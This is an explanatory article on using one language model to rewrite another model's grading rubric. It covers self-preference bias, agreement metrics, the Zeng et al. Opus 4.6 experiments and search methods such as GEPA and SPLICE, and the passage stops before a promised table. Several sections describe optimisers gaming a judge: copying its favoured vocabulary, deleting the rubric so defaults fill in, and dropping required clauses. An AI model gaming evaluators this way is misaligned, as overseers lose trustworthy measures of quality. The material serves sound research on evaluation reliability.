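# Using a stronger model to edit another model's evaluation procedure, and the risk of self-preference

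## How one model edits another model's way of judging

Developers of language models need to grade far more text than people can read, so they often have another language model, called the judge, do the grading. The judge receives a question, an answer (or two answers to compare) and a written evaluation procedure. The procedure sets out the criteria and scale (usually called the rubric), the order of steps, the score to give when in doubt, the format of the verdict, and sometimes a few examples. Judges often disagree with people, and the procedure's wording causes some of the disagreement. Rewording it by hand is slow, and several research groups now give that job to a second language model, called the proposer, which is often stronger than the judge. The proposer reads evidence of the judge's errors and edits the procedure without changing the judge's weights (the numerical parameters set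 in training).

Many judges rate their own writing too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of eight judges of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. If the proposer and the judge come from the same developer, the edited judge might come to favour that developer's models. Whether this can happen depends on which model has each role in the loop.

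### One round, on a three-line rubric

Each round starts with answers that have reference labels, usually from people, giving the scores or choices the judge should reproduce. The judge scores the answers using the current procedure. The proposer then receives the procedure, the judge's errors and perhaps the judge's explanation of them, and writes an edit. The judge scores answers again using the edited procedure, and an acceptance rule determines whether to keep the edit.

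Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, ran a loop of this kind with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as proposer and with labels from HelpSteer2, a public collection of model answers that people have rated. In one run the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and its task was to rate how wordy each answer was on a scale from 0 to 4. Cut down to three lines, the rubric after the first edit came to this:

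- Score 1: a little too brief, with useful context missing.
- Score 2: about right for the question. Start here, and move only on clear evidence.
- Score 3: a little too wordy, with detail that the question did not call for.

One user asked for a step in GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically when code changes, and received a short block of code with a brief explanation. The judge gave the answer a 2, but the label was 1. Opus took this and two similar cases as a sign that the judge relied too much on its default, and it broadened the description of score 1 to include correct but minimal answers that lack reasoning, caveats or practical steps.

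The diagnosis was plausible, but the edit did not fix the case that had prompted it. According to the judge's own tally, that answer got a 2 again in each of the next three rounds, while several other answers labeled 2 now got a 3. An edit can read well without fixing the error, so someone has to rerun the judge before trusting the edit.

Acceptance rules differ a good deal. Zeng and colleagues had none in the strict sense: they instructed Opus to revert an edit after a regression, and they tested whatever rubric came out of the fifth and last round. The commonest rule is to keep an edit if it scores better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write the measured gain on n items as

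Δ̂ = (1/n) Σ [r(new, xᵢ) − r(old, xᵢ)],

where r is 1 for a correct response to item xᵢ and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer writes several candidates, and the rule adopts the best of them if its Δ̂ is above zero. On ten items one changed verdict moves Δ̂ by ten percentage points, so luck alone can carry an edit through. Hu and Tang's models rewrote instructions for classification and arithmetic, not for judging, but the statistics carry over. With 16 items to select on, the final score stood 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on fresh items. With 256 it stood 1 to 5 points above. A loop therefore needs a held-out set, meaning labelled items that neither the proposer nor the acceptance rule has used.

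### Measures of agreement

A judge's agreement with the labels can be measured in several ways, and one measure can improve while another does not. Suppose people have labelled five answers and two judges score them. One judge assesses each answer, if imperfectly, and the other is useless because it gives every answer a 2.

| Answer | Human label | Judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
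| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Exact-match agreement is the share of items on which the two scores are equal. The judge matches on A and D, so its agreement is 2/5, or 40%. Mean squared error averages the squared differences, so large misses count more than small ones. Here it is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 4)/5 = 1.2, and lower is better. Some studies instead report mean absolute error, which averages the absolute differences and is 4/5 = 0.8 here.

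The constant judge scores better than the real one on all three measures. It matches on 60% of the items, and its mean squared error and mean absolute error are both 0.4. The example is plausible, since the labels in the wordiness run above also bunched around 2.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement goes beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect if the two raters used each score as often as they do but assigned the scores independently. People used 2 on 60% of the items and the judge on 40%, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For score 3 the product is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and no other score occurs in both columns. So pₑ = 0.32 and κ = (0.40 − 0.32)/0.68, or about 0.12. For the constant judge pₒ and pₑ are both 0.60, and κ is exactly 0. The real judge is poor, but kappa at least puts it ahead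 of a judge that reads nothing. (In its plain form kappa ignores how far off a wrong score is, so it does not replace the error measures.)

Correcting for chance agreement matters on real data as well. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a majority vote of three judges agreed with the human majority on 69.2% of the items, with a kappa of only 0.30. One judge alone, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 50.0% and a kappa of 0.08. In *Who Judges Matters*, by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), two human annotators agreed on 66.5% of their items, slightly less than the judges' vote, but had a higher kappa of 0.48. These annotators could also declare a tie, and their chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, was about 35%, compared with about 56% for the judges' vote.

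### Two loops with different targets

The loop described so far, judge calibration, changes the judge to increase its agreement with reference labels. In a different loop, optimisation against a judge, the judge stays fixed while an optimiser edits another system's prompt, or trains its weights, until the judge scores that system's output higher. It is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other because both involve a judge, a model that rewrites instructions and a metric that improves.

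*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on contract review, compliance and code-quality systems, describes two loops running side by side. One loop rewrote the prompts of agents that review documents. The other ran a judge over items with expert labels, computed exact match and mean absolute error, analysed the mismatches and rewrote the judge's prompt. *SPLICE* (2026), a method for searching over prompts, was also used to calibrate a judge. On HelpSteer2, it tuned a rubric so that the judge's scores ranked answers more like people did. The resulting rubric included an instruction not to lower the overall score for low marks on two of the dimensions.

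Exploitation occurs when the measured score rises but the quality it stands for does not, and it takes a different form in each loop. In calibration, the measured score is agreement, and the quality is good judgement on answers the loop has never seen. The crudest case is the constant judge in the table. Wahi saw this happen when an edit deleted a judge's rubric. The surrounding software filled in a 3 for every missing score, and the mean absolute error improved from 0.96 to 0.92. A subtler case arises when the loop has no human labels and aims for agreement among judges instead. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the rubric clauses on which five judges from three providers disagreed most. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

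For optimisation against a judge, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the average score the judge gives, Ĵ, from the average true quality of the graded work, J. The clearest sign of an exploit is a step at which Ĵ rises and J falls, though an exploit may also raise Ĵ and leave J flat. The second pattern appeared in one of the document-review prompts, after an edit told the agent to use the judge's favoured vocabulary in its explanations. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more precisely than before.

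Calibrating a judge successfully does not guarantee that it is safe or useful to optimise against. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares ways of setting up a judge and finds that finer rating scales often improved the models trained on its scores without consistently making its verdicts more accurate. A judge can also agree with people on ordinary answers but have a weakness that appears only when a model is optimised against it. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the field has begun to improve evaluators with the same kind of loop that those evaluators supervise, so an error in the calibrated judge shapes how the next system changes.

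### Deserved and undeserved preference

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference means that it overrates the outputs of other models in its family, which are models from the same developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. A strong model may pick its own answer most of the time because its answer is usually better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a plain win rate is not enough to distinguish this case from bias.

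Separating them takes some independent standard of which answer is better, such as a human verdict or a solution that a program can check. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the bookkeeping. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let LSP, for legitimate self-preference, be the rate at which the judge picks itself in those cases, and let ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, be the rate at which it picks itself when its answer is worse. Then

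Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP).

The left-hand product is the share of comparisons the judge wrongly awards to itself, and the right-hand product is the share it wrongly awards to its rival. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's 100 times and deserves to win 60. It picks itself in 54 of those 60 cases and in 12 of the other 40. LSP is 0.90, ILSP is 0.30, and the bias is 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, which matches the gap between the 66 wins it awarded itself and the 60 it deserved. ILSP is the number to track because the two kinds of error can cancel out in the bias. If the judge had picked itself in only 6 of the 40, the bias would be zero, although it would still have awarded itself six wins it didn't deserve.

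Where no such standard exists for every answer, researchers can test for self-preference by having different judges score the same answers. Awuni and colleagues did this with four families of open-weight models. In pairwise comparisons, the judge from the Yi family gave Yi answers 49.7% of the available credit, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. The Yi answers were weak, so the Yi judge could give them less than half the credit and still score them higher than the other judges did.

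Models do not always favour themselves or their own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference persists when judges follow written criteria, but it found no strong preference for self or family among Llama judges on a medical benchmark. In *Play Favorites* (2025), which adjusts for answer quality, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT judges favoured themselves, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. The cause is also disputed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews possible explanations, including that models recognise their own text, that they favour text they find predictable, and that their uncertainty on hard questions looks like bias in the statistics.

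### How a shared family could bias the edited judge

A proposer that writes only instructions does not have its own work graded, because the judge scores answers and the proposer wrote none of them. Suppose Claude edits the rubric of another Claude model, unrelated models write the graded answers, people supply the labels, and a numerical rule accepts or rejects the edits. Self-preference cannot arise in this setup because no model rates its own output or that of a related model. A shared model family could distort the result only if the design differed in some way, and there are four places where that could happen.

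The judge may grade answers from the proposer's model family. When the proposer describes a good answer, it may describe features typical of its own family's answers, such as a certain density of caveats or the use of headed lists. Any judge that follows such a rubric will score that family higher, even if the judge comes from another developer. If the judge belongs to the family too, its existing bias toward related models adds to the effect, and an edit that loosens a strict criterion could give that bias more room. Models can also be related through training data. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour student models trained on the outputs of a model related to the judge, a problem known as preference leakage, so developers' names don't reveal every relationship between models.

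A model related to the proposer may have to approve the text of an edit. This is the only arrangement in which a model grades the proposer's own writing. In Wahi's loop for document-review prompts, a model called the Teacher judged whether each proposed edit was general, concise and workable before it was tried. The loop applied an edit only if it passed a set of mechanical checks and the Teacher approved it, and kept the edit only if the pass rate on a rerun was at least as high as before. The rerun limits the damage from a Teacher that is too lenient toward a related model's writing, but a good edit that the Teacher rejects is never tested. All of the agents and judges came from one model family, so it is unclear from Wahi's report whether an unrelated Teacher would have decided differently.

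The reference labels may come from a related model. Human labels are expensive, and Wahi's code-quality benchmark had them for only 15 of its 54 code directories. A strong model scored the other 39, after tuning had brought it within 0.3 points of the human scores on average. If the labelling model and the judge share a preference, an edit that strengthens that preference in the judge raises the agreement figure just as a real improvement would. This is probably the most serious of the four, because the acceptance rule depends on these labels, and a held-out set labelled the same way will also show the edit as an improvement.

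The proposer and judge may also share blind spots, leaving some errors undiagnosed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes this problem for judges and the models they grade. A GPT judge may pass a clinical text containing a mistake that GPT models generally miss. A proposer from the same family would have the same problem. Human labels help because they flag the item even if neither model can detect the mistake. But the proposer still has to explain why the judge's verdict differs from the label, and if it cannot detect the mistake, it may attribute the difference to noise or to the wrong criterion. The judge would then improve less than it could, and its remaining errors would tend to be the ones both models miss.

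It is unclear how much blind spots depend on model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer substantially more often if they share a developer or base architecture. Accurate models also share wrong answers more often, whoever made them, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that errors become more similar as capability rises. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. If that holds for proposers, choosing one from another company adds less independence than it seems to.

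A proposer from the same family as the judge might also be better at predicting how the judge will read an instruction, and so may write edits that work. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) offers some support from outside judging. Advice that came from a model's own reasoning raised its scores by 3.5 points on average, while advice from other models raised them by 1.3. But that experiment used coding tasks and compared a model with itself rather than with a sibling. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and did not find consistent signs that the gains came from privileged access to their own workings, which counts somewhat against the idea. A larger gain in agreement from a related proposer is therefore ambiguous. If the proposer understands the judge better, the gain should survive on human labels and on answers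 from unrelated models, whereas a gain that came from related labels or related answers should shrink there.

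## Claude Opus 4.6 as editor of other models' rubrics

The wordiness run comes from an appendix to a paper by Zeng and colleagues. The paper is mainly about self-modelling, which is a model's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether a small change to a prompt would change its answer. In the appendix they look for a practical use for this ability. If a judge can explain how it scores, a stronger model might repair the judge's rubric better with that explanation than with a list of the judge's errors.

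Zeng and colleagues deliberately started with a bad rubric. Its six criteria were directness, thoroughness, accessibility, precision, brevity and context. These conflict in pairs, because a thorough answer is rarely brief, plain language is less precise, and background delays the direct answer. The rubric ended with an instruction to use one's best judgment when the criteria conflicted. HelpSteer2 has human labels from 0 to 4 on five axes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and Zeng and colleagues used the same rubric for all five, changing only the axis name in the first line. For helpfulness, the rubric at least described the right quality, and the proposer had to resolve the conflicts between criteria. For the other axes, the proposer had to notice that the judge was using a description of a helpful answer to score a different quality, such as coherence.

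Each axis had 150 labelled answers, 75 for the loop and 75 held out. In each of the five rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 received the evidence from ten answers. After the last round, the judge scored the held-out answers with the final rubric. Zeng and colleagues repeated this with three random seeds and 45 judges. Three of the judges were Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5). The other 42 came from three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each in its original form and in 13 versions with extra training on questions about its own behaviour but not on judging. The judge had no memory of earlier rounds, but Opus 4.6 could see all its previous edits and the evidence behind them.

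The materials rule out some ways a shared model family could bias the result. About 1,000 people in the United States supplied the labels, and at least three rated each answer (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). NVIDIA's Nemotron models wrote 86% of the answers, Mistral's Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote the rest. So no judge graded its own answers or those of another model in its family, and no model had to approve what Opus wrote.

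### Outcomes and self-reports

Opus received one of two kinds of evidence. In the outcome runs, it saw the ten answers, the judge's score for each with a one-sentence reason, the human labels and a summary of the errors. In the self-report runs, the judge reviewed its results, then wrote up to 5,000 characters on how it had understood the task, which features it had attended to and which shortcuts it had used. Opus received this account and the number of correct scores, but not the answers.

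Opus could add, remove or change only one or two sentences, unless it was reverting an edit after a regression. It had to write its edits to work for new answers, not just the ten it had been given, and keep the whole rubric under 500 words.

For every judge without the extra training, including the Claude models, the rubrics Opus wrote from self-reports had a higher error on the held-out answers than those it wrote from outcomes. Zeng and colleagues' explanation is that these judges reported conflicts in the rubric that had not affected their scores, so Opus wrote edits for a problem that did not exist. In each of the three open-weight families, Opus wrote better rubrics from the self-reports of the best trained version than from outcomes.

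But "best" here means the version with the largest gap in test error in favour of self-reports. Zeng and colleagues chose it from 13 trained versions in each family, using the same test results that they then reported. Suppose the two kinds of evidence were equally good and each version's gap was pure noise, equally likely to favour either kind. The chance that all 13 gaps would favour outcomes is then 1 in 8,192, so at least one would almost certainly favour self-reports. The average over all 13 versions is better evidence because it involves no such selection, and on that average the order reversed only for GPT-OSS.

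Another drawback of selecting by the gap is that a version can win either because its self-reports led to a good rubric or because its outcome run went badly wrong. Zeng and colleagues print transcripts for one axis (verbosity) and one seed, including those of the GPT-OSS-20B version that won in its family. That version had learned to predict its own outputs. The table gives the test errors of four runs and, for comparison, a constant judge. The last column is the error summed over the 75 held-out answers.

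| Judge | Evidence given to Opus | Mean squared error | Total over 75 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | Self-report | 0.813 | 61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | Outcomes | 0.427 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained | Self-report | 0.613 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained | Outcomes | 2.800 | 210 |
| Always answers 2 | None | about 0.573 | about 43 |

The trained judge's gap of 2.187 comes mostly from its failed outcome run. If all five axes and three seeds count equally, this one pair of runs adds about 0.15 to the version's average gap. The original judge with plain outcomes has the lowest error of the four, so in this example a developer who wanted an accurate judge would have done best without the extra training or the self-reports.

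### What Opus did in the verbosity runs

With the original judge and self-reports, Opus immediately identified the main fault, that the six criteria described quality, not verbosity. The judge had reported that the labels were all 2 and that it had been treating longer answers as better. Opus replaced the whole rubric with the wordiness scale described earlier, on which 2 is the default. This exceeded the two-sentence limit, which was reasonable because no edit that short could have turned a helpfulness rubric into a verbosity rubric. Opus then broadened score 1, made the rubric stricter about giving a 3, and finally had the judge check for missing practical details before giving a 2.

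The trained judge's first self-report mistakenly described 4 as the score for a very concise answer. Opus rejected this after comparing it with the examples in the report, which included a short answer labelled 1. It rewrote the rubric to give wordier answers higher scores and added a warning not to invert the scale. In the next round, the judge reported that it gave a 3 or 4 to nearly anything longer than three sentences, so Opus added a default of 2 and an instruction to lean towards lower scores. By the end, the judge could give a score above 2 only after finding at least two places where the answer repeated information.

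Zeng and colleagues think such reports helped because they were compact. The trained judge tended to describe one shortcut at a time, so Opus could counter it with a one-line instruction. The original judge scattered its rules through long comments on individual answers and framed them differently each round. This explanation fits the transcripts, but they note that it rests on a single axis and seed.

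In the trained judge's outcome run, Opus never worked out what the labels measured. It first wrote a scale for how well an answer's length suited the question, with 4 as a perfect fit. When accuracy dropped, it went back to the original helpfulness rubric and added warnings about padding. In the last round, it noticed that the judge had explained one score by saying that 4 meant most verbose, and took this for the misunderstanding behind all the errors. Its final rubric had the judge rate overall quality and give verbose, padded answers a low score.

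Zeng and colleagues describe this as Opus identifying an inversion too late, and remark that the final rubric should have benefited from the insight yet had an error of 2.800. The labelling guidelines suggest a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators a scale running from 0 for succinct to 4 for verbose, so the judge had the direction right and Opus reversed it. An error of 2.800 is slightly worse than the roughly 2.57 expected from drawing each score at random from 0 to 4.

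The set-up was partly to blame. With every answer, the judge received a fixed line giving 0 as the worst score and 4 as the best, whatever the axis, and Opus could not edit that line. This wording suits helpfulness but is misleading for verbosity. The instructions to Opus also mentioned human preference labels without explaining the scale, so Opus had to infer its meaning from ten labels, nearly all of them 2, which varied too little to show which end of the scale was which.

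### A better criterion or a base rate

Both self-report runs ended with a rubric that made 2 the default. This may be a real improvement in the criterion, because most answers are about the right length and the judge had found fault too often. Or Opus may have learned which label is common and passed that on to the judge.

The label distribution gives a way to check. If the labels have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a judge that gives every answer the score c has an expected squared error of

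σ² + (c − μ)².

Wang and colleagues report a mean of 1.9999 and a standard deviation of 0.7571 for the human verbosity labels. A judge that always answers 2 therefore has an error of about 0.573 over the whole dataset. After five rounds with a frontier model as editor, both self-report runs had larger errors of 0.613 and 0.813.

The comparison is approximate because the 75 test answers are a sample, and the constant judge's error could easily be 0.1 higher or lower on a different sample. The gap of 0.04 between the trained judge and the constant judge is well within that range. Only the original judge with outcomes, at 0.427, looks better than the constant judge, and confirming that would require the constant judge's error on the same answers. The appendix has no transcript for that run, so we can't tell whether its rubric also favored 2.

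The constant judge does even better on the ten answers used in the loop. The loop seems to have reused these answers in every round, since the transcripts show the same ten item numbers throughout. Going by the labels that the judges quoted, at least seven of the ten were 2, so always answering 2 would have matched at least 70%. The original judge never got above 40% in its self-report run, and the scores it got right were the least informative kind. In the trained judge's third round, Opus wrote that the judge had four scores right and that all four were 2s.

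A default can still be reasonable. When a judge has only weak evidence about an answer, moving its score towards the average label will lower its squared error, and a sensible human grader does something similar. But the gain depends on the particular set of answers. HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, had closely related guidelines but shorter answers, and its verbosity labels had a mean of 1.53 and a standard deviation of 0.93. A judge that always answers 2 has a squared error of about 1.08 on HelpSteer, nearly twice its error on HelpSteer2. A developer who calibrated a judge on one model's answers and then used it on a terser model could see a similar rise in error.

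The guidelines also show where Opus's criteria departed from how people had labelled answers. In one of the annotators' worked examples, the answer to a yes-or-no question is simply "No". It gets full marks for helpfulness and a 0 for verbosity. On the scale Opus wrote for the original judge, a 0 means too terse to be useful, so this answer should get a 2. Another example, a list of twenty separate things to try against eczema, gets a 4 for verbosity. Under the trained judge's final rubric, it could get no more than a 2 unless the judge found repeated information. According to the guidelines, a very long list usually counts as verbose even if each item is succinct, and rich detail can make an answer verbose just as repetition can.

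These errors are large when they occur, since a miss by two points adds 4 to the total squared error. Opus had come to treat verbosity as a fault, which is perhaps the ordinary sense of the word, while the annotators were rating how short or long each answer was relative to the request. Opus might have avoided this if it had been given the guidelines, or a few answers labeled 0 and 4. A default of 2 hides the mistake because the two concepts differ most on rare answers.

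A constant judge is also a useful comparison on the other axes. The table gives the best single whole-number score for each axis, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Agreement between annotators is measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

| Axis | Mean label | Standard deviation | Best constant score | Its mean squared error | Annotator agreement |
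|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 3 | 1.63 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 3 | 1.61 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Zeng and colleagues average the test error over the five axes. A loop that only found the best constant score for each axis would reach about 0.99 on that average. Their summary chart compares the two kinds of evidence but includes neither a constant judge nor the unedited rubric, so it cannot show how much of any gain came from learning the common label. There may also be little to gain on coherence and complexity, since the labels vary little and the annotators agreed only moderately.

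### A regression of one answer

The rule about undoing edits had a large effect given the small sample. In the original judge's self-report run, accuracy fell from 40% in the third round to 30% in the fourth, a difference of one verdict out of ten. Opus called this a regression and removed the guideline it had just added, which had made the judge more cautious about scores of 3 and 4.

A score of four out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the judge's true accuracy were 40% and each round had used ten new answers, an edit with no effect would have looked like a regression about 41% of the time. Reusing the same ten answers removes that noise, but the rule then depends only on those ten verdicts, and an edit that makes one of them wrong may still help on most other answers.

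The trained judge's outcome run shows the same problem at a lower level. Its accuracy went from 10% to 0%, back to 10%, and down to 0% again, and Opus twice reverted because of a single lost correct answer. Accuracy was also the wrong measure to watch, because the final test used squared error. Between the second and third rounds, the judge gained one exact match while its mean squared error on the ten answers fell from 3.50 to 1.80. Comparing squared errors on all 75 development answers would have required more calls to the judge but given Opus far better grounds for keeping or dropping an edit. Later systems replace this conversational trial and error with a search over many candidate rubrics.

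### How far a proposer can trust a self-report

The experiment is meant to compare what the judge did with how it describes itself, but the self-reports also included many of the judge's results, which it had just seen and copied in. Opus used these results as evidence, rejecting the trained judge's claim about the scale based on the labels in that judge's own report.

The original judge made copying errors in its reports. In the first three, it reported the label for answer 61, one of the ten, as 2, but in the last two it listed its own score of 0 for that answer as correct. In the fourth round it listed four correct scores when the loop had counted three. In the fifth it listed six, although Opus's remarks imply that no round had gone above four. It reported another answer's label as 1 in one report and 2 in the next. Over three reports, it described answer 39 as being about a carrot myth,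 then as a failed rewriting task, then as facts about a chemical symbol.

In a self-report run, Opus had little to check such claims against. The instructions for runs with outcomes told it to trust the examples if they disagreed with the judge's account, but it could not do this without seeing the examples. Self-reports from untrained judges may therefore have performed poorly for two reasons, a lack of self-knowledge and careless record-keeping, and the design does not separate them. Giving Opus both the true outcomes and the self-report would help separate them. The prompt template allowed this, but Zeng and colleagues report results only for each kind of evidence alone.

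Self-reports can also improve after training without better self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues separated the gain on their main benchmark that came from producing output in a readable format from the gain that came from answering more accurately when the format was right. For the version of GPT-OSS-20B trained on all the tasks together, only 38% of the gain came from more accurate answers. The figure was 45% for Llama and 88% for Qwen.

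A separate experiment in the same paper also found that reports could look useful without being accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an auditor that tried to provoke unsafe behaviour from a target model over 100 scenarios, with or without the target's own report of its weak points. The report made little difference, mostly within the margin of error. After training, Llama and GPT-OSS wrote more specific reports and the auditor relied on them more, even where their accuracy fell (Claude Opus 4.5 did the scoring). A judge that gives clear but wrong explanations could mislead a proposer in the same way.

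### The Claude judges

The study does not test whether Claude edits rubrics differently for Claude judges, although three of the 45 judges were Claude models. Opus 4.6 was the only proposer, so nobody can compare its edits for Claude Haiku 4.5 with those of an outside model. The Claude judges also differed from the open-weight ones in size and ability, and a stronger judge may get more out of any rubric. Isolating the effect of family would require proposers from at least two companies, each editing rubrics for judges from both.

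The results are weak evidence against the suggestion that a proposer understands a related judge better. If Opus 4.6 were especially good at interpreting another Claude model's account of itself, self-reports might have been at least as useful as outcomes for the Claude judges. They were less useful, as they were for the other judges. This evidence is weak because even a perfect reader would do badly with an inaccurate report.

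Zeng and colleagues come closer to the question in their main experiments, where models estimated how often a given change to a prompt would flip their own or another model's answer. They trained one model on another's behaviour as well as on its own, and compared how well the two predicted the same target. If models had privileged access to their own workings, each should predict itself better than another model can.

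Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. On a skill scale where 0 means no better than an uninformed baseline, Qwen scored 0.129 at predicting itself, while GPT-OSS scored 0.067 at predicting Qwen. GPT-OSS scored 0.125 at predicting itself, while Qwen scored 0.085 at predicting GPT-OSS. However, Qwen predicted Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour better than Llama did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that general ability matters at least as much as identity, but they caution that the Llama comparison is hard to interpret because the models started from very different levels of skill.

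This tentatively favours choosing a capable model as proposer over a related one. All the skill scores are low, and the task was to predict flipped answers, not how a judge will respond to a new sentence in its rubric. If a model does not reliably predict itself better than an outsider does, there is less reason to expect a sibling model to predict it better than an outsider. However, the models Zeng and colleagues compared came from different developers, so they did not test siblings.

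## Systems that search for better evaluation instructions

Claude Opus 4.6 revised a single rubric in one long conversation. Other systems search over many versions of the instructions, and they differ mainly in how they choose which version to keep or edit further and in what they learn from failed versions.

### GEPA and Pareto selection

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a general method for improving prompts. A model uses the current prompt to work through some items, and GEPA stores a trace of each attempt and feedback on the result. A second model, called the reflection model, reads the traces and feedback, looks for the cause of the errors and rewrites the prompt. GEPA scores the new prompt item by item and adds it to a pool of candidates. When the prompt is a judge's evaluation procedure, the reflection model is the proposer, and the feedback is the human label, ideally with the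 reasons for it.

A candidate can stay in the pool if it is best on some items, even if its average is poor. Suppose a judge scores four answers under three candidate rubrics. For each answer, the judge earns 1 point if its score matches the human label, half a point if it is off by one, and nothing if it is off by more.

| Rubric | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
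| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |

Selecting only for the best average would keep just A. Pareto selection drops B, because A does at least as well on every answer and better on answer 2. But it keeps C, the only rubric that gets answer 4 right. C may contain a useful rule for similar answers, and the proposer can build on it later.

This has a drawback for judges. A rubric that gives every answer a 4 is right on every answer labelled 4, so the search can keep it for those items even though it involves no judgement. The final choice therefore has to depend on all the items, and preferably on new ones.

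MLflow, a platform for developing machine-learning systems, offers GEPA as a tool for bringing judges closer to human labels. According to MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer*, the tool needs at least ten traces with human labels and works better with a mix of positive and negative labels. By default, it allows four evaluation calls per training example, so ten examples allow 40 calls, enough to try about four rubrics on the full set. In the sample code, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini is both the judge, which decides whether a chatbot was polite, and the reflection model, which proposes changes to the judge's rubric. Human labels still determine the score, so the main risk is that gpt-5-mini has to diagnose errors it has just made itself.

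The best source here for GEPA's held-out results on judges is *RUBRICWORLD*, which proposes a rival method and uses GEPA as a baseline. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA for five rounds with three judges, using human scores as labels. It raised accuracy by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points on EIR, a private set of short answers by teachers, and by 0.6 to 4.7 points on ASAP 2.0, a public collection of student essays. These figures may understate what GEPA can do, because researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

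GEPA can rewrite any part of a prompt. *SPLICE* divides the prompt into sections and lets the developer freeze some of them to prevent edits. A critic model lists what fails and what works in each editable section, and the proposer uses both lists. SPLICE then compares the candidate prompts on validation items that the proposer never sees, with a penalty for length. In a stress test, optimisers without frozen sections dropped required clauses to raise the measured score. For a judge, the obvious sections to freeze are the scale and the output format. But an edit elsewhere in the prompt can still change how the judge applies a frozen section.

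### Eval-Skill: a workflow, then principles

Some systems have a model write a new rubric for every question. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that this can make a judge worse. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, Qwen3 8B was right on 57.04% of questions without a rubric and on 50.63% with rubrics it wrote itself. The rubric writer saw only the question, so it often left out whatever distinguished the four answers, or set rigid criteria that did not fit them.

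Their alternative, Eval-Skill, produces one document for each domain, such as factuality or safety, and the judge uses it for every question in that domain. The document, which they call a skill, has a workflow (what to check, in what order, and how to settle ties) and usually a list of principles for particular situations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning mode on, is always the proposer. It builds a skill from 100 labelled cases:

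1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers the cases without a skill, and the proposer drafts a workflow for each batch of four cases. The judge then answers the cases with these drafts, and the proposer refines them.
2. The proposer uses the drafts to write five new workflows with different priorities. The judge tries each one on all 100 cases. The best two go forward, along with a third that the proposer makes by merging them.
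3. For each of the three workflows, the judge answers the cases again. The proposer adds principles batch by batch and merges them into one list. For the most accurate of the three, it repeats the merge several times with the batches in a different order.
4. The version with the highest accuracy on the 100 cases becomes the skill. A workflow without principles can win.

The factuality skill produced this way for Qwen3 8B instructs the judge to check every factual claim first and rule out answers with serious errors. The judge then checks whether answers follow the instructions in the question, and uses clarity only to break ties. The skill also includes a principle against treating a safe refusal as evasive.

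The acceptance rule uses the same 100 cases that the proposer has read, including their labels, so the winner's score on them will be too high. The test uses the remaining cases, which the search didn't use. The labels are the benchmark's own choice of the best answer. This table gives the average accuracy over the five domains of RewardBench 2. The naive skill is simpler and doesn't use Eval-Skill's search over workflows.

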